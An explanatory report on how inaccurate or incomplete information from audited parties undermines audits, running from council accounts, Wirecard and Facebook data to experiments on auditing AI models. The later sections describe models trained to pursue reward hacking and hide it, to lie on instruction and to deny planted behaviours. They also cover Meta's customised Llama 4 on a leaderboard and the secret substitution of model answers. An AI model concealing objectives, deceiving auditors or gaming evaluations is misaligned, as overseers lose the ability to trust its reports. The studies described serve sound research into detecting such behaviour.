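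No single audit firm accounts for the fall. In the National Audit Office's 2021 figures, every firm's on-time rate was between 37% and 54%. Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA), which appoints the auditors of most of these bodies, gives several causes in *If you can't deliver improved timeliness of audits*. They include a shortage of skilled audit staff, more demanding regulation, unusual transactions, and councils with too few finance staff. Of these, only the shortage of council finance staff is mainly about the supply of information.

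The backlog of local government audits reached almost 1,000, according to *More local government bodies receive disclaimed audit opinions* (2026) by ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute. In 2024 the government responded with six legal deadlines, or "backstops". The first required bodies to publish all audited accounts up to 2022/23 by 13 December 2024, and the last falls on 30 November 2028. An auditor who hasn't gathered enough evidence by the backstop generally has to disclaim or qualify the opinion, whatever the reason for the gap.

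PSAA's *Local government audit opinion data* (2026) gives the results for the main accounts of the bodies in its scheme, leaving out pension funds:

| Opinion | 2023/24 accounts, at 28 February 2025 | 2024/25 accounts, at 27 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 179 (39.0%) | 183 (40.0%) |
| Disclaimed because of the backstop | 217 (47.3%) | 188 (41.1%) |
| Qualified because of the backstop | 8 (1.7%) | 43 (9.4%) |
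| Disclaimed or qualified for other reasons | 7 (1.5%) | 7 (1.5%) |
| Not yet delivered | 48 (10.5%) | 36 (7.9%) |
| Total | 459 | 457 |

By 31 March 2026, auditors had delivered 433 opinions for 2024/25, of which 185 were clean and 240 disclaimed or qualified, according to PSAA's *May 2026 update* (2026).

*Outcomes of the 27 February 2026 local audit backstop*, a statement by the minister for local government (McGovern, 2026), reports that 91% of all local bodies published their 2024/25 accounts by the backstop. This is a remarkable recovery in timeliness, although the backstop fell almost eleven months after the year end and about 45% of bodies received a disclaimer. Late or missing evidence now shows up mainly in the opinion, so a researcher who compared lags before and after 2024 would miss most of what happened.

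The disclaimers may result from incomplete audits in earlier years rather than late evidence from councils in the same year. South Norfolk Council, for example, put its 2024/25 disclaimer down to earlier incomplete audits. An auditor normally starts from last year's audited balances and checks what has changed. After a disclaimer there are no audited opening balances, so the next auditor has to test amounts that built up over several years. By then, the staff who could have supplied the missing evidence may have left.

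Recovery has been slower than the government planned. In December 2025 McGovern (2025) told Parliament that many bodies would keep receiving disclaimers for 2025-26 and 2026-27, and that the government hoped to clear those caused by the backstops by the end of 2027-28. The housing and local government ministry (MHCLG) acknowledged in its *Ministerial letter to local audit firms* that auditors had done much less rebuilding work than it had hoped. Bill Butler, who chairs PSAA and the new Local Audit Office, told MPs in June 2026 that the system was out of "intensive care" but still in "high dependency" (Lepper, 2026, *Survey reveals audit still struggling*).

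The next backstop date, for the 2025/26 accounts, is 31 January 2027. MHCLG's *Overhauling the local audit system* (2026), published on 30 November, opened a consultation on deadlines for the 2028/29 and 2029/30 accounts.

The gaps also affect other audits. To audit the accounts that combine the whole British public sector, the National Audit Office needs audited figures from councils. Only 5% of English authorities submitted audited accounts on time for 2024-25, according to Civil Service World's *NAO refuses to sign off Whole of Government Accounts for third year* (2026). The office disclaimed its opinion for the third year running, and Eichler (2026) reported in *Government accounts disclaimed again over local audit gaps* that it cited the problems in local government.

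### Which English bodies were late with their drafts

The government's *Addressing the local audit backlog in England* lists the bodies that missed each backstop and shows whether each had published its unaudited draft accounts in time, about six weeks before the backstop, so that the public could inspect them. Of the 50 bodies that missed the backstop for 2023/24, 22 had been late with their drafts. For 2024/25, 3 of 33 had been late. Of the other 30, eight had their auditor's opinion by the backstop but published it late, two had no auditor, and 20 had a draft but no opinion.

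Late drafts therefore explain much less of the problem than they did a year earlier. However, auditors need more than a draft, and the list doesn't show whether the working papers were late or unusable.

The accounting firm EY, which audits about a fifth of these bodies, published a more direct measure in *From reset to recovery* (2026). Its auditors scored each body's readiness for the 2024-25 audit on eight criteria, which covered the timing and quality of the draft accounts and working papers, the evidence for accounting estimates, access to finance staff, and the number of errors the auditors found. Almost 90% of bodies produced their drafts on schedule, but only five were fully ready. The most persistent problem was the quality of the evidence, such as property valuations that used inconsistent methods and asset registers that didn't match other records. At two councils, the auditors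 could not score five of the eight criteria because the working papers had not arrived by the backstop.

EY then divided the bodies into four groups by readiness and counted the internal control weaknesses its auditors had reported. There were 21 in the best-prepared group, 60 in the second, 98 in the third and 99 in the least prepared. The count for the last group is probably too low because the auditors completed fewer tests there.

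According to EY, better-prepared councils were also much more likely to move from a disclaimer to a qualified opinion. Disclaimers fell from 76% of the opinions EY issued for 2023-24 to 59% for 2024-25. EY's auditors completed less of their work at more complex bodies, with 78% of procedures completed at police and fire bodies but only 51% at unitary authorities, which are councils that run all local services in their area. Results still varied widely among bodies of the same type, and some large, complex ones supported almost every test.

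EY's readiness scores are the best evidence in England that poor information from the audited party weakens audits, but they overstate how well readiness predicts the result. EY's staff assigned the scores, and two of the criteria count errors found during the audit. EY also concentrated its early effort on bodies it judged ready and likely to recover, so an unprepared council may have received a disclaimer partly because EY gave it less attention. A fairer test would score each council before the audit and give every council the same amount of the auditors' time.

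EY also has an interest in stressing the councils' part in late audits. In July 2026, the National Audit Office's *MHCLG advances devolution plans with expansion of Strategic Authorities* attributed late audits to limited capacity in the audit market and the need to audit increasingly complex accounts to higher standards. Both explanations are probably right, but for different councils.

### The US Department of Defense

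The US Department of Defense has failed every department-wide audit since the first in 2018. The auditors have usually issued a disclaimer for lack of evidence, as they did for fiscal 2025, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon Again Misses Clean Audit, Maintains 2028 Target to Pass* (2025).

The Pentagon left a worldwide pool of spare parts for the F-35 fighter out of its accounts. Noury (2025) reported in *Pentagon fails financial audit for 8th year in a row* that the department could not provide or obtain reliable data on whether the parts existed, whether the records covered them all, or what they were worth. The auditors concluded that the omission made the accounts materially wrong. It was one of many problems, and they reported 26 material weaknesses, which are control failures serious enough that a major error could go undetected.

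A shortage of auditors is a less likely explanation at the US Department of Defense than in England. About 1,600 auditors made 700 site visits for the 2023 audit, at a cost of $187 million, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Pentagon fails its financial audit for sixth straight year*. The auditors could not make up for records the department didn't have or couldn't match. The department has about 149 financial management systems, some of which run on 50-year-old code.

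On 16 November 2026 the inspector general announced that the department had failed its fiscal 2026 audit, its ninth failure in a row. The department's chief financial officer, Jules Hurst, told Reuters that 14 of the 25 parts of the department with their own audits had passed, up from 11 the year before (The Straits Times, *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances*, 2026). Breaking Defense counted only 12, with four more clean opinions expected by February 2027, according to UA.News' *Pentagon fails audit for ninth consecutive year*. On either count, the parts with clean opinions hold little more than half of the department's assets.

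The department aims to get a clean opinion for the whole department in fiscal 2028, and plans to combine its 25 separate audits into eight before then. To avoid the department's oldest systems, officials took data from 61 core systems on a newer platform and drew the auditors' samples from it. Hurst calls passing "ultimately a time problem" because AI tools let auditors test more data. More testing will help where the records exist, but it won't fix omissions like the F-35 spare parts.

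## Cases where supplied information was checked against another source

An audit based on false information can finish on time and end in a clean opinion, so it may not show up in figures on late reports and disclaimers. The error is found only when someone compares the information with another source. Researchers did this systematically for pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. In three other cases, involving the payments company Wirecard, a Facebook dataset and Meta's AI model Llama 4, outsiders noticed a mismatch after many people had already relied on the information.

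### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many heavily polluting factories to commission a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays a private audit firm, whose staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the waste water and boiler emissions, and report to the state's pollution regulator. Competition pushed prices so low that many audit firms probably didn't take all the measurements. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory, cost about 40,000.

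Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly chose about half of 473 factories and changed four things there:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, and nothing from the factory.
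- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These visits are called back-checks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other factories went on hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of these factories, without telling the auditors that this might happen.

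| Share of readings | System | Auditors | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, all pollutants | Ordinary | 85% | 56% |
| Within the legal limit, all pollutants | Reformed | 67% | 62% |
| Just under the limit (75–100% of it), airborne particles | Ordinary | 73% | 19% |
| Just under the limit (75–100% of it), airborne particles | Reformed | 39% | 14% |

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the back-check readings were over it. Auditors reported many readings just under the limit, probably because these attract less attention than very low ones. The reform cut the gap between the two compliance rates by 81%, from 29 percentage points to about 5.

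Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the factories in the reformed system, so the improvement didn't come only from better firms joining the trial. Those factories also polluted less by the end, and the dirtiest ones, which risked the harshest penalties, made most of the cuts.

The trial cannot show how much of this came from the back-checks, because each factory in the reformed system got the whole package and the sample was too small to test the parts separately. Duflo and colleagues doubt that some parts would work alone. Even with back-checks, a reputation for leniency would still bring an auditor business if factories chose their own auditors. Without anyone checking the readings, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing them.

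The evidence about the separate parts is weaker. Reported pollution in the reformed system jumped when the accuracy bonus began. Among audit firms hired by the factories themselves, those whose clients had recently had a back-check reported more accurately, though the researchers call this evidence tentative. A regulator that introduced only back-checks should probably expect a smaller improvement than 81%.

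The auditors in Gujarat could take samples from the boiler stack themselves, but they gave the regulator false readings because the factories paid them and hardly anyone checked. Before the trial, which began 13 years after the audit scheme did, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, and the back-checks measured by how much.

### Wirecard's bank balances

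Wirecard, a German card payment processor, reported that much of its revenue came from business with three partner companies in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines. The partners supposedly paid most of what they owed into accounts that a trustee held for Wirecard at OCBC, a bank in Singapore.

EY audited Wirecard for about a decade. *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*, in The Irish Times, reports that between 2016 and 2018 EY did not ask OCBC directly whether it held the cash Wirecard claimed to have there. EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard. EY has argued that Singapore's bank secrecy laws required it to rely on the trustee. The Irish Times (2023) reported that EY came close to uncovering the fraud in 2016, when a statement from the trustee left Wirecard's managers urgently looking for an explanation. The trustee then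 confirmed to EY that he held the cash.

In 2019 the Financial Times questioned whether Wirecard's partner business was real, drawing on whistleblowers and internal documents. Wirecard's supervisory board hired a second accounting firm, KPMG, to investigate. In its *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020), KPMG said it could not determine whether the partner revenues from 2016 to 2018 existed.

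In the documents KPMG received, the balances in Wirecard's books matched the trustee's confirmations exactly, but only because Wirecard's accountants had entered each quarter's confirmed balance as a single sum. KPMG received no bank statements for about €1 billion of payments into the trust accounts. It could trace only €85 million, which had gone into accounts at Wirecard's own bank.

KPMG also received more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019. Their totals differed from the partners' statements by at most 0.017%, and KPMG's unfinished analysis had raised no significant doubts about the data's authenticity. In September 2026 the presiding judge in the criminal trial of three former Wirecard managers said there was no indication that the partner business had existed (dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026)). If the judge is right, the records closely matched statements about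 business that never took place.

Wirecard also delayed the investigation. It supplied some documents months late and others not at all, and repeatedly postponed interviews. It gave KPMG a list of board resolutions and later produced a resolution that wasn't on it, so KPMG could not tell whether the list was complete. Wirecard had said no formal minutes existed for its 2016 and 2017 meetings with the partners, but EY gave KPMG such minutes four days before the report's date. The management board never supplied the final representation letter KPMG requested.

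By then a new trustee had taken over, and the money had supposedly moved to two other banks. KPMG visited them, and an employee at a branch of one said the bank was holding the money for Wirecard. Scanned confirmations from both banks named Wirecard companies as the owners. KPMG still wanted replies sent directly from the departments that normally handle such requests, but the pandemic delayed them, so KPMG declined to judge whether the scans were reliable.

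Wirecard drew a different conclusion from the same evidence. In *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020), published six days after the date of KPMG's report, the company said that its partner revenues had been verified to the standard of an annual audit. It listed the trustee's confirmations among the documents it had given KPMG.

In mid-June 2020 EY told Germany's financial regulator that it had received incorrect balance confirmations for €1.9 billion. On 22 June Wirecard announced that the money was missing, according to ESMA, the European Union's securities markets regulator. The company soon filed for insolvency. At least three annual audits had probably failed to detect the false balances.

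The insolvency administrator has found no trace of the money, which recent court coverage puts at €1.7 billion, and judges have presented the defendants with forged account balances and sham contracts (dpa-AFX's *Urteil im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht* (2026)). Wirecard's former top accountant, von Erffa, admitted forging documents but denied any part in the wider fraud. The Irish Times (2022) reported that forged papers about a €50 million payment went to both KPMG and EY. The former chief executive, Markus Braun, denies all charges and says he believed the money existed. The court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* (2026).

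An investigation for the German parliament, led by the auditor Martin Wambach, found serious shortcomings in EY's audits of Wirecard for 2014 to 2016, including reliance on executives' spoken assurances on key questions. For 2018, Wambach concluded that EY appeared to have checked the partner revenues only indirectly, through confirmations from the partners and the trustee (The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*). The partners and the trustee were part of the arrangement that EY was supposed to test.

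Asking a bank to confirm an account helps an auditor only if the request reaches the bank. Before the Italian food company Parmalat collapsed in 2003, its auditor, Grant Thornton, sent requests for confirmation of an account to an address that Parmalat had supplied and that belonged to one of the company's lawyers (Fortune (2020)).

### Facebook's data for academics

Social Science One, a consortium founded in 2018, gave academics access to Facebook data for research on elections and democracy. One dataset covered every web address that users had shared publicly at least 100 times since January 2017. It included the number of views, clicks, shares and reactions, broken down by factors such as country, age and political leaning.

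Facebook gave misinformation researchers data that left out the roughly half of its US users whose political leanings it could not detect. Researchers had used the data for about two years before the error came out, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021). Facebook told them on 10 September 2021 that it had excluded these users by accident. The error affected an unknown number of papers but not the data for other countries (Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*).

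An omission like this can greatly change a result. Suppose false stories made up 4% of the links seen by users with clear political leanings and 1% of those seen by everyone else, and the two groups saw the same number of links. The true share would be 2.5%, but the dataset would give 4%.

Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, found the error when he noticed that the dataset did not match Facebook's "Widely Viewed Content Report", which covers what its users see most (Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021)). Both sources came from Facebook, but the comparison revealed the error because nobody had adjusted one to fit the other.

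A few weeks before Facebook's announcement, other researchers looking for bias in the same data published a research note on how the 100-share threshold can change even basic statistics. They knew about the threshold because Facebook had disclosed it, but they didn't know about the missing users. According to their addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, they then accepted an invitation from Facebook's academic partnership team to find out how the error had affected their analysis.

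Werdmuller (2021) quoted another researcher, Buntain, on his blog as saying afterwards that the academics should have demanded more effort to show that the data was valid. For example, they could have asked Facebook how many US users were in the dataset and compared that with the number it reported publicly. This would probably have revealed that half of the US users were missing.

### The Llama 4 model on the leaderboard

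LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, is a public ranking of AI models. Visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer, and the site turns the votes into scores. When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its head of generative AI advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", in a post that Willison reproduced on his blog. That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

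Many users assumed that the score belonged to the downloadable model Meta had released. When they tried it, they noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen on LMArena. LMArena then published more than 2,000 comparisons, including the prompts, answers and votes. These comparisons showed that the submitted version gave longer answers with more formatting, and LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters (The Decoder (2025)).

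LMArena changed its policies and tested the released version. By 11 April that version ranked below several older competitors, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (AIChief (2025)). The mistaken impression lasted only days because thousands of people could run the released model and compare it with the one on the site. Outsiders can't make this comparison when a developer keeps a model internal. When users can reach a model only through the developer's servers, they can still compare answers, but an evaluator needs further proof that the tested model is the one in use.

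Meta had disclosed part of the truth. The model's name on LMArena included the word "Experimental", and the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, as Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledged. But readers could not tell from this that the result did not apply to the downloadable model. LMArena's score may have been accurate for the version it received, but anyone deciding whether to use Llama 4 needed a score for the downloadable version.

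LMArena depends on developers to supply the models it ranks. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study critical of LMArena, suggests that the ranking became less reliable as its organisers gradually made concessions to certain large providers.

### Deliberate deception and honest error

Someone at Wirecard set out to deceive the auditors, whoever the court finds responsible. Facebook called its omission an accident and apologised. The Llama 4 case is harder to classify because Meta chose to submit a customised model and labelled it experimental, but the label was easy to misread in Meta's favour. A Meta executive denied that the company had manipulated the model to get better scores (Neowin).

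Wrong or incomplete information from the audited party can make an auditor's conclusion wrong, whether or not the party meant to mislead. EY signed off on accounts that included cash nobody has found. Researchers published results about American Facebook users based on data that left out half of them. The omission would have distorted the results just as much if Facebook had made it on purpose.

The motive matters more when an auditor chooses how to check. An honest error usually leaves other records unaffected, so a second document from the same company may expose it. Someone who is deceiving the auditor has a reason to make that document agree. Wirecard's trustee was formally an outside party, so his confirmations would have ranked fairly high under the usual rules for audit evidence, but in practice they were less reliable than Facebook's report about itself.

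Consistency between documents is therefore much better evidence against mistakes than against fraud. To guard against fraud, an auditor needs a source that the audited party didn't choose and can't easily influence, and must find the source's contact details independently. Checking with such a source also catches honest errors, but it costs more, so an auditor may have to save it for the claims that most benefit the audited party.

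Penalties do little to reveal an omission that a company's staff haven't noticed, though they might lead the company to test its data before handing it over.

### Why known cases cannot show how common errors are

People know about these cases because a second source existed and someone used it. Giglietto had another Facebook report, and Llama 4's users had the model itself. If Facebook had never published that report, the error might have stayed hidden for years longer.

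A list of known errors is therefore weak evidence of how often errors happen, because its length also depends on how many audits were checked. Suppose people have found 10 errors among 1,000 audits by comparing some of them with a second source. If the comparison always reveals an error and the compared audits were typical, the error rate is about 2% if they compared 500 audits, but about 20% if they compared only 50.

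The checked audits may not be typical. KPMG investigated Wirecard because journalists had raised suspicions, and audits that attract suspicion probably contain more errors than most. But an organisation that expects a check may take more care, which would make errors rarer among the checked audits. Without knowing why some audits were checked, a researcher can't tell which effect is larger.

Known cases also give a misleading picture of how long errors last. The Llama 4 confusion lasted days and the Facebook error about two years, but errors that no one has found, including any that have lasted ten years, aren't counted.

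The best way to estimate the error rate is to check a random sample. The back-checks of factories under Gujarat's ordinary system come closest to this. Auditors reported compliant readings 29 percentage points more often than the back-checks found them. However, the researchers did not choose these factories entirely at random, because they gave priority to those whose auditors also worked in the reformed system. About a third of factories under the ordinary system also submitted no audit report in the second year, and the dirtiest factories may have been more likely not to submit one.

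The 29 points are also a net figure, so if an auditor wrongly reported one factory as compliant and another as non-compliant, the two errors would cancel out. Pollution varies from day to day, so a back-check can differ from an honest reading. But chance alone would not put so many of the auditors' readings just under the limit.

The Gujarat figure describes auditors who falsified readings in one market, so it can't be applied to the data that AI developers give evaluators. To produce a comparable estimate for AI, someone would have to randomly sample the test results, incident records and model versions that developers supply, and compare each with a source the developer had not prepared for the evaluator. Many internal records may have no such source.

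## Experiments that vary how much an AI auditor can see

Researchers can measure how much access matters by planting a known flaw in an AI model and giving auditors different levels of access to it. Anthropic ran such an experiment in 2025. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a form of reward hacking, which means earning high marks in training by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task well. They also trained the model to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

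*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Those teams could examine the model's weights and training data. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find it, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026).

With only four teams, the result could be due to chance. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access. That team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the game also can't show which of them mattered.

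Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, tested the value of training data separately. They studied customers who retrain a developer's model on their own data, sometimes to remove its safeguards. An AI agent audited eight harmful and five harmless retrained models, 20 times each with each set of tools. It gave each model a risk score from 0 to 10. None of the tools showed the agent weights or activations.

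A common measure for such scores is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the auditor gives a randomly chosen harmful model a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect auditor gets 1.

| What the agent could do | AUROC | Harmful models caught at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
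| Query the original and retrained models | 0.563 | 1.4% |
| Run a standard test for harmful answers | 0.761 | 19.4% |
| Read the training data | 0.849 | 23.1% |
| Read the data, query the models and adapt the standard test | 0.865 | 47.7% |
| Use all the tools | 0.811 | 56.2% |

With queries alone, the agent did barely better than guessing, because many of the harmful models misbehaved only when a request took a particular form, which the training data often revealed. The training data may also have helped the three successful teams in Anthropic's game as much as the weights did.

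The figures in the last column are uncertain because the agent made only 100 audits of harmless models with each set of tools, so a 1% false-alarm rate depends on a single audit.

### The argument that black-box access is not enough

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. They pointed out that black-box tests are limited to sampling outputs and depend on what the evaluator thinks to ask. They also noted that outsiders could only query GPT-4 and Claude 2, yet some of the most effective attacks on them were computed on open models with full access and then reused. So in their view, an auditor should have white-box access even to a model that the public will only query.

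Their paper surveys techniques and shows what each level of access makes possible, but doesn't measure how much each level improves an audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, which defends black-box access as the minimum, ends with the question of when an auditor needs more. Sarah Cen, who co-wrote it, later worked on the experiments by Goyal and colleagues, which address that question.

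### Varying access, queries and computing power together

Auditors want more access, while companies resist it to protect trade secrets and privacy. Goyal and colleagues suspected that this dispute focused too narrowly on access, because an auditor with little access might make up for it with more queries or computing power.

The researchers simulate the auditor. They choose a property to detect in models for which they already know the answer, and train a small neural network, called a probe, to detect it. They repeat the training for many combinations of access, number of queries and probe size, and record how well each probe does on examples not used in training. If a probe with little access and many queries does as well as one with more access and few queries, an auditor could use more of one resource to make up for having less of the other.

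At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only the model's answer. At the next level, it receives the numerical score or probabilities behind the answer. Further levels provide the activations of the neural network's hidden layers, which are the layers between the input and the output, starting with the last and moving back towards the input.

| | Fairness gaps | Substituted answers | Lies |
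|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Computing power (parameters in the probe) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Least access | Prediction | Prediction | Text of the reply |
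| Most access | Score and three hidden layers | Score and three hidden layers | Word probabilities and six hidden layers |

### Fairness gaps

Each classifier in the first task makes a yes-or-no prediction from five numbers, one of which indicates which of two groups the input belongs to. The fairness gap is the difference between the classifier's average predictions for the two groups. A probe trained on 1,155 classifiers had to estimate the gap for classifiers outside its training set.

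More queries and larger probes reduced the average error more than greater access did. A larger probe cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large probe, the predictions alone gave quite accurate estimates.

Basic statistics would suggest this, since a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. For example, a lending model might approve 60% of applicants in one group and 40% in the other. An auditor who compares approval rates from two decisions per group gets an estimate with a standard error of about 49 percentage points. With 50 decisions per group, the standard error falls to about 10 points. Seeing the model's hidden layers may make each query a little more informative, but the auditor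 mainly needs more decisions.

### Substituted answers

In the second task, the developer cheats by running the model on a different input from the one the auditor sent and reporting that answer instead. A lender might report "approved" for an applicant its model rejects, using the model's answer for a similar applicant. Goyal and colleagues chose the substitute input to be as close as possible to the real query while producing the opposite prediction with similar confidence. The probe saw one query and one reported response at a time and had to judge whether the model had given that response to that query.

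When the probe had access only to predictions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 however many queries or parameters it had. Adding the score behind the prediction raised the AUROC by 0.08, averaged over the different amounts of data and computing power, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer added 0.05, perhaps because it still carried information about the input that later layers had lost. These gains bring the average to roughly 0.69, well short of reliable detection. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

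An auditor who has never seen this particular model learns nothing from a single "approved", because that answer could come back whether or not the developer is honest. The hidden layers help because they reflect the input the developer actually used, which may differ from the one the auditor sent.

That depends on the developer passing on genuine activations. A developer willing to swap answers might also alter the activations, though Goyal and colleagues argue that activations from several layers are harder to fake than one answer. They add that detecting such a fake would require a sophisticated probe and consistency checks across many samples.

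Black-box auditors can sometimes catch substitution, despite the score of 0.50. *API-TAIL* (2026) deals with companies that sell access to a named language model and secretly answer some requests with another. The method calculates how likely the named model would be to write the text that customers receive. It detected a swap of 10% of responses at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, and raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on 26 honest services. The auditor sees no internal data from the company under audit but needs a way to score text with the named model, which serves as an independent reference that the probe in Goyal and colleagues' second task lacked.

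### Lies told by language models

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used existing language models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. In each conversation, a user asked whether a statement was true or false, and hidden instructions told the model either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instructions.

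| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer had a slightly higher average AUROC than one with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers. Almost all the benefit of access came from the layer nearest the output, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

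The averages combine models with very different results. The AUROC from the text of the replies alone was 0.78 for Mistral's model and 0.91 for Google's Gemma. Full access raised it by 0.21 for Mistral's model but only 0.08 for Gemma. More transcripts could make up for missing hidden layers only with Mistral's model. An access rule based on tests of one model could therefore require too little access, or more than necessary, for another.

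The researchers then tried the trained probes on three other kinds of lie. In one, the model denies knowing something when a user states a harmful purpose. In another, under similar pressure, it picks a different answer from the one it normally gives. In the third, it claims the opposite of its established description of itself. With full access and the most data, the AUROC averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training but only 0.67 on the new kinds. When the model changed its normal answer, the AUROC fell to 0.49 for Meta's Llama and 0.47 for Mistral's model, no better than guessing.

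When the probe could see hidden layers, training it on more transcripts usually lowered its score on unfamiliar lies slightly, and more access did too for the second kind of lie. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probe learned details specific to one kind of lie, perhaps including traces of the instruction to deceive. An auditor who tested a lie detector only on the kind of lie it was trained on would be far too confident in it. To correct this, the auditor needs examples of other kinds of lie, which more access to the same conversations doesn't provide.

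### When data can replace access

The trade-off depends on how much the model's outputs reveal about what the auditor wants to know. In the fairness task, every prediction contributes to the average, so more predictions can replace access. In the substitution task, predictions alone don't show whether the developer swapped them, no matter how many the auditor collects. Lie detection is in between, because the text of a reply contains some clues and a hidden layer contains more.

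Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, give a mathematical version of this idea. Their auditor has to predict a model's decisions from a set of queries and answers, plus any explanation the model gives. They proved that a signal from inside the model can raise the accuracy of the best possible auditor by at most

√(I / 2)

where I is the amount of information (measured in nats) that the signal adds about the decision, beyond what the auditor already has. If I is 0.02, the gain is at most 10 percentage points. If the queries and explanations already reveal everything that the signal does, I is zero and white-box access adds nothing.

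Two studies of medical prediction models fit this pattern. In the first, *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained small neural networks on simulated patients and planted a relationship in some of them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra acted as the auditor. For these networks, its ability to run code mattered more than its access to the weights. It recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs in which it could execute code, on networks with up to 38,401 weights, and did as well with predictions alone as with the weights. When it had the weights but couldn't run code, it became unreliable on a network of only 3,457 weights.

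The second study in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026) used records from a large stroke trial. Liu and Yang planted one flaw in each of 24 models, such as a risk factor with its effect reversed. Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs using queries alone. All three failures were on the model with the smallest reversed effect. Liu and Yang also gave Astra the weights of two unflawed networks. Its written approximation of the networks then reproduced 95.1% of the variation in their predictions, compared with 94.7% from queries alone.

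These models have 25 inputs, most of them yes-or-no facts about a patient, so an auditor can change one input at a time and map much of what the model does. Language models accept far too many different inputs for this method. Liu and Yang had also told Astra which three kinds of flaw to look for, and a script written for the task found all 24.

Astra's long lists of reported problems show a risk of replacing access with automated querying. Of the 1,089 reported problems that could be checked, 60% failed the check that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of those that failed were real but small irregularities, and 15% of the reports described something that wasn't found in the model.

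Outputs don't settle every question about fairness either. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) tests how strongly a concept affects a language model's decisions by changing the model's activations. This method often found substantial bias where an ordinary black-box test found little. The result is consistent with Goyal and colleagues, whose fairness gap is by definition a property of the outputs. An auditor who can't change the activations has to reword the input to measure one concept's influence, and rewording can change other things as well. A different black-box test confirmed the bias, so better-designed queries can sometimes find what a standard test misses.

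### Hidden behaviours in language models

Human auditing games are hard to repeat, because the teams know the answer afterwards. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

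The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, then had the target continue a piece of text, write the user's side of a conversation, or complete an answer someone else had begun.

White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing. No tool, white-box or otherwise, improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest group of models.

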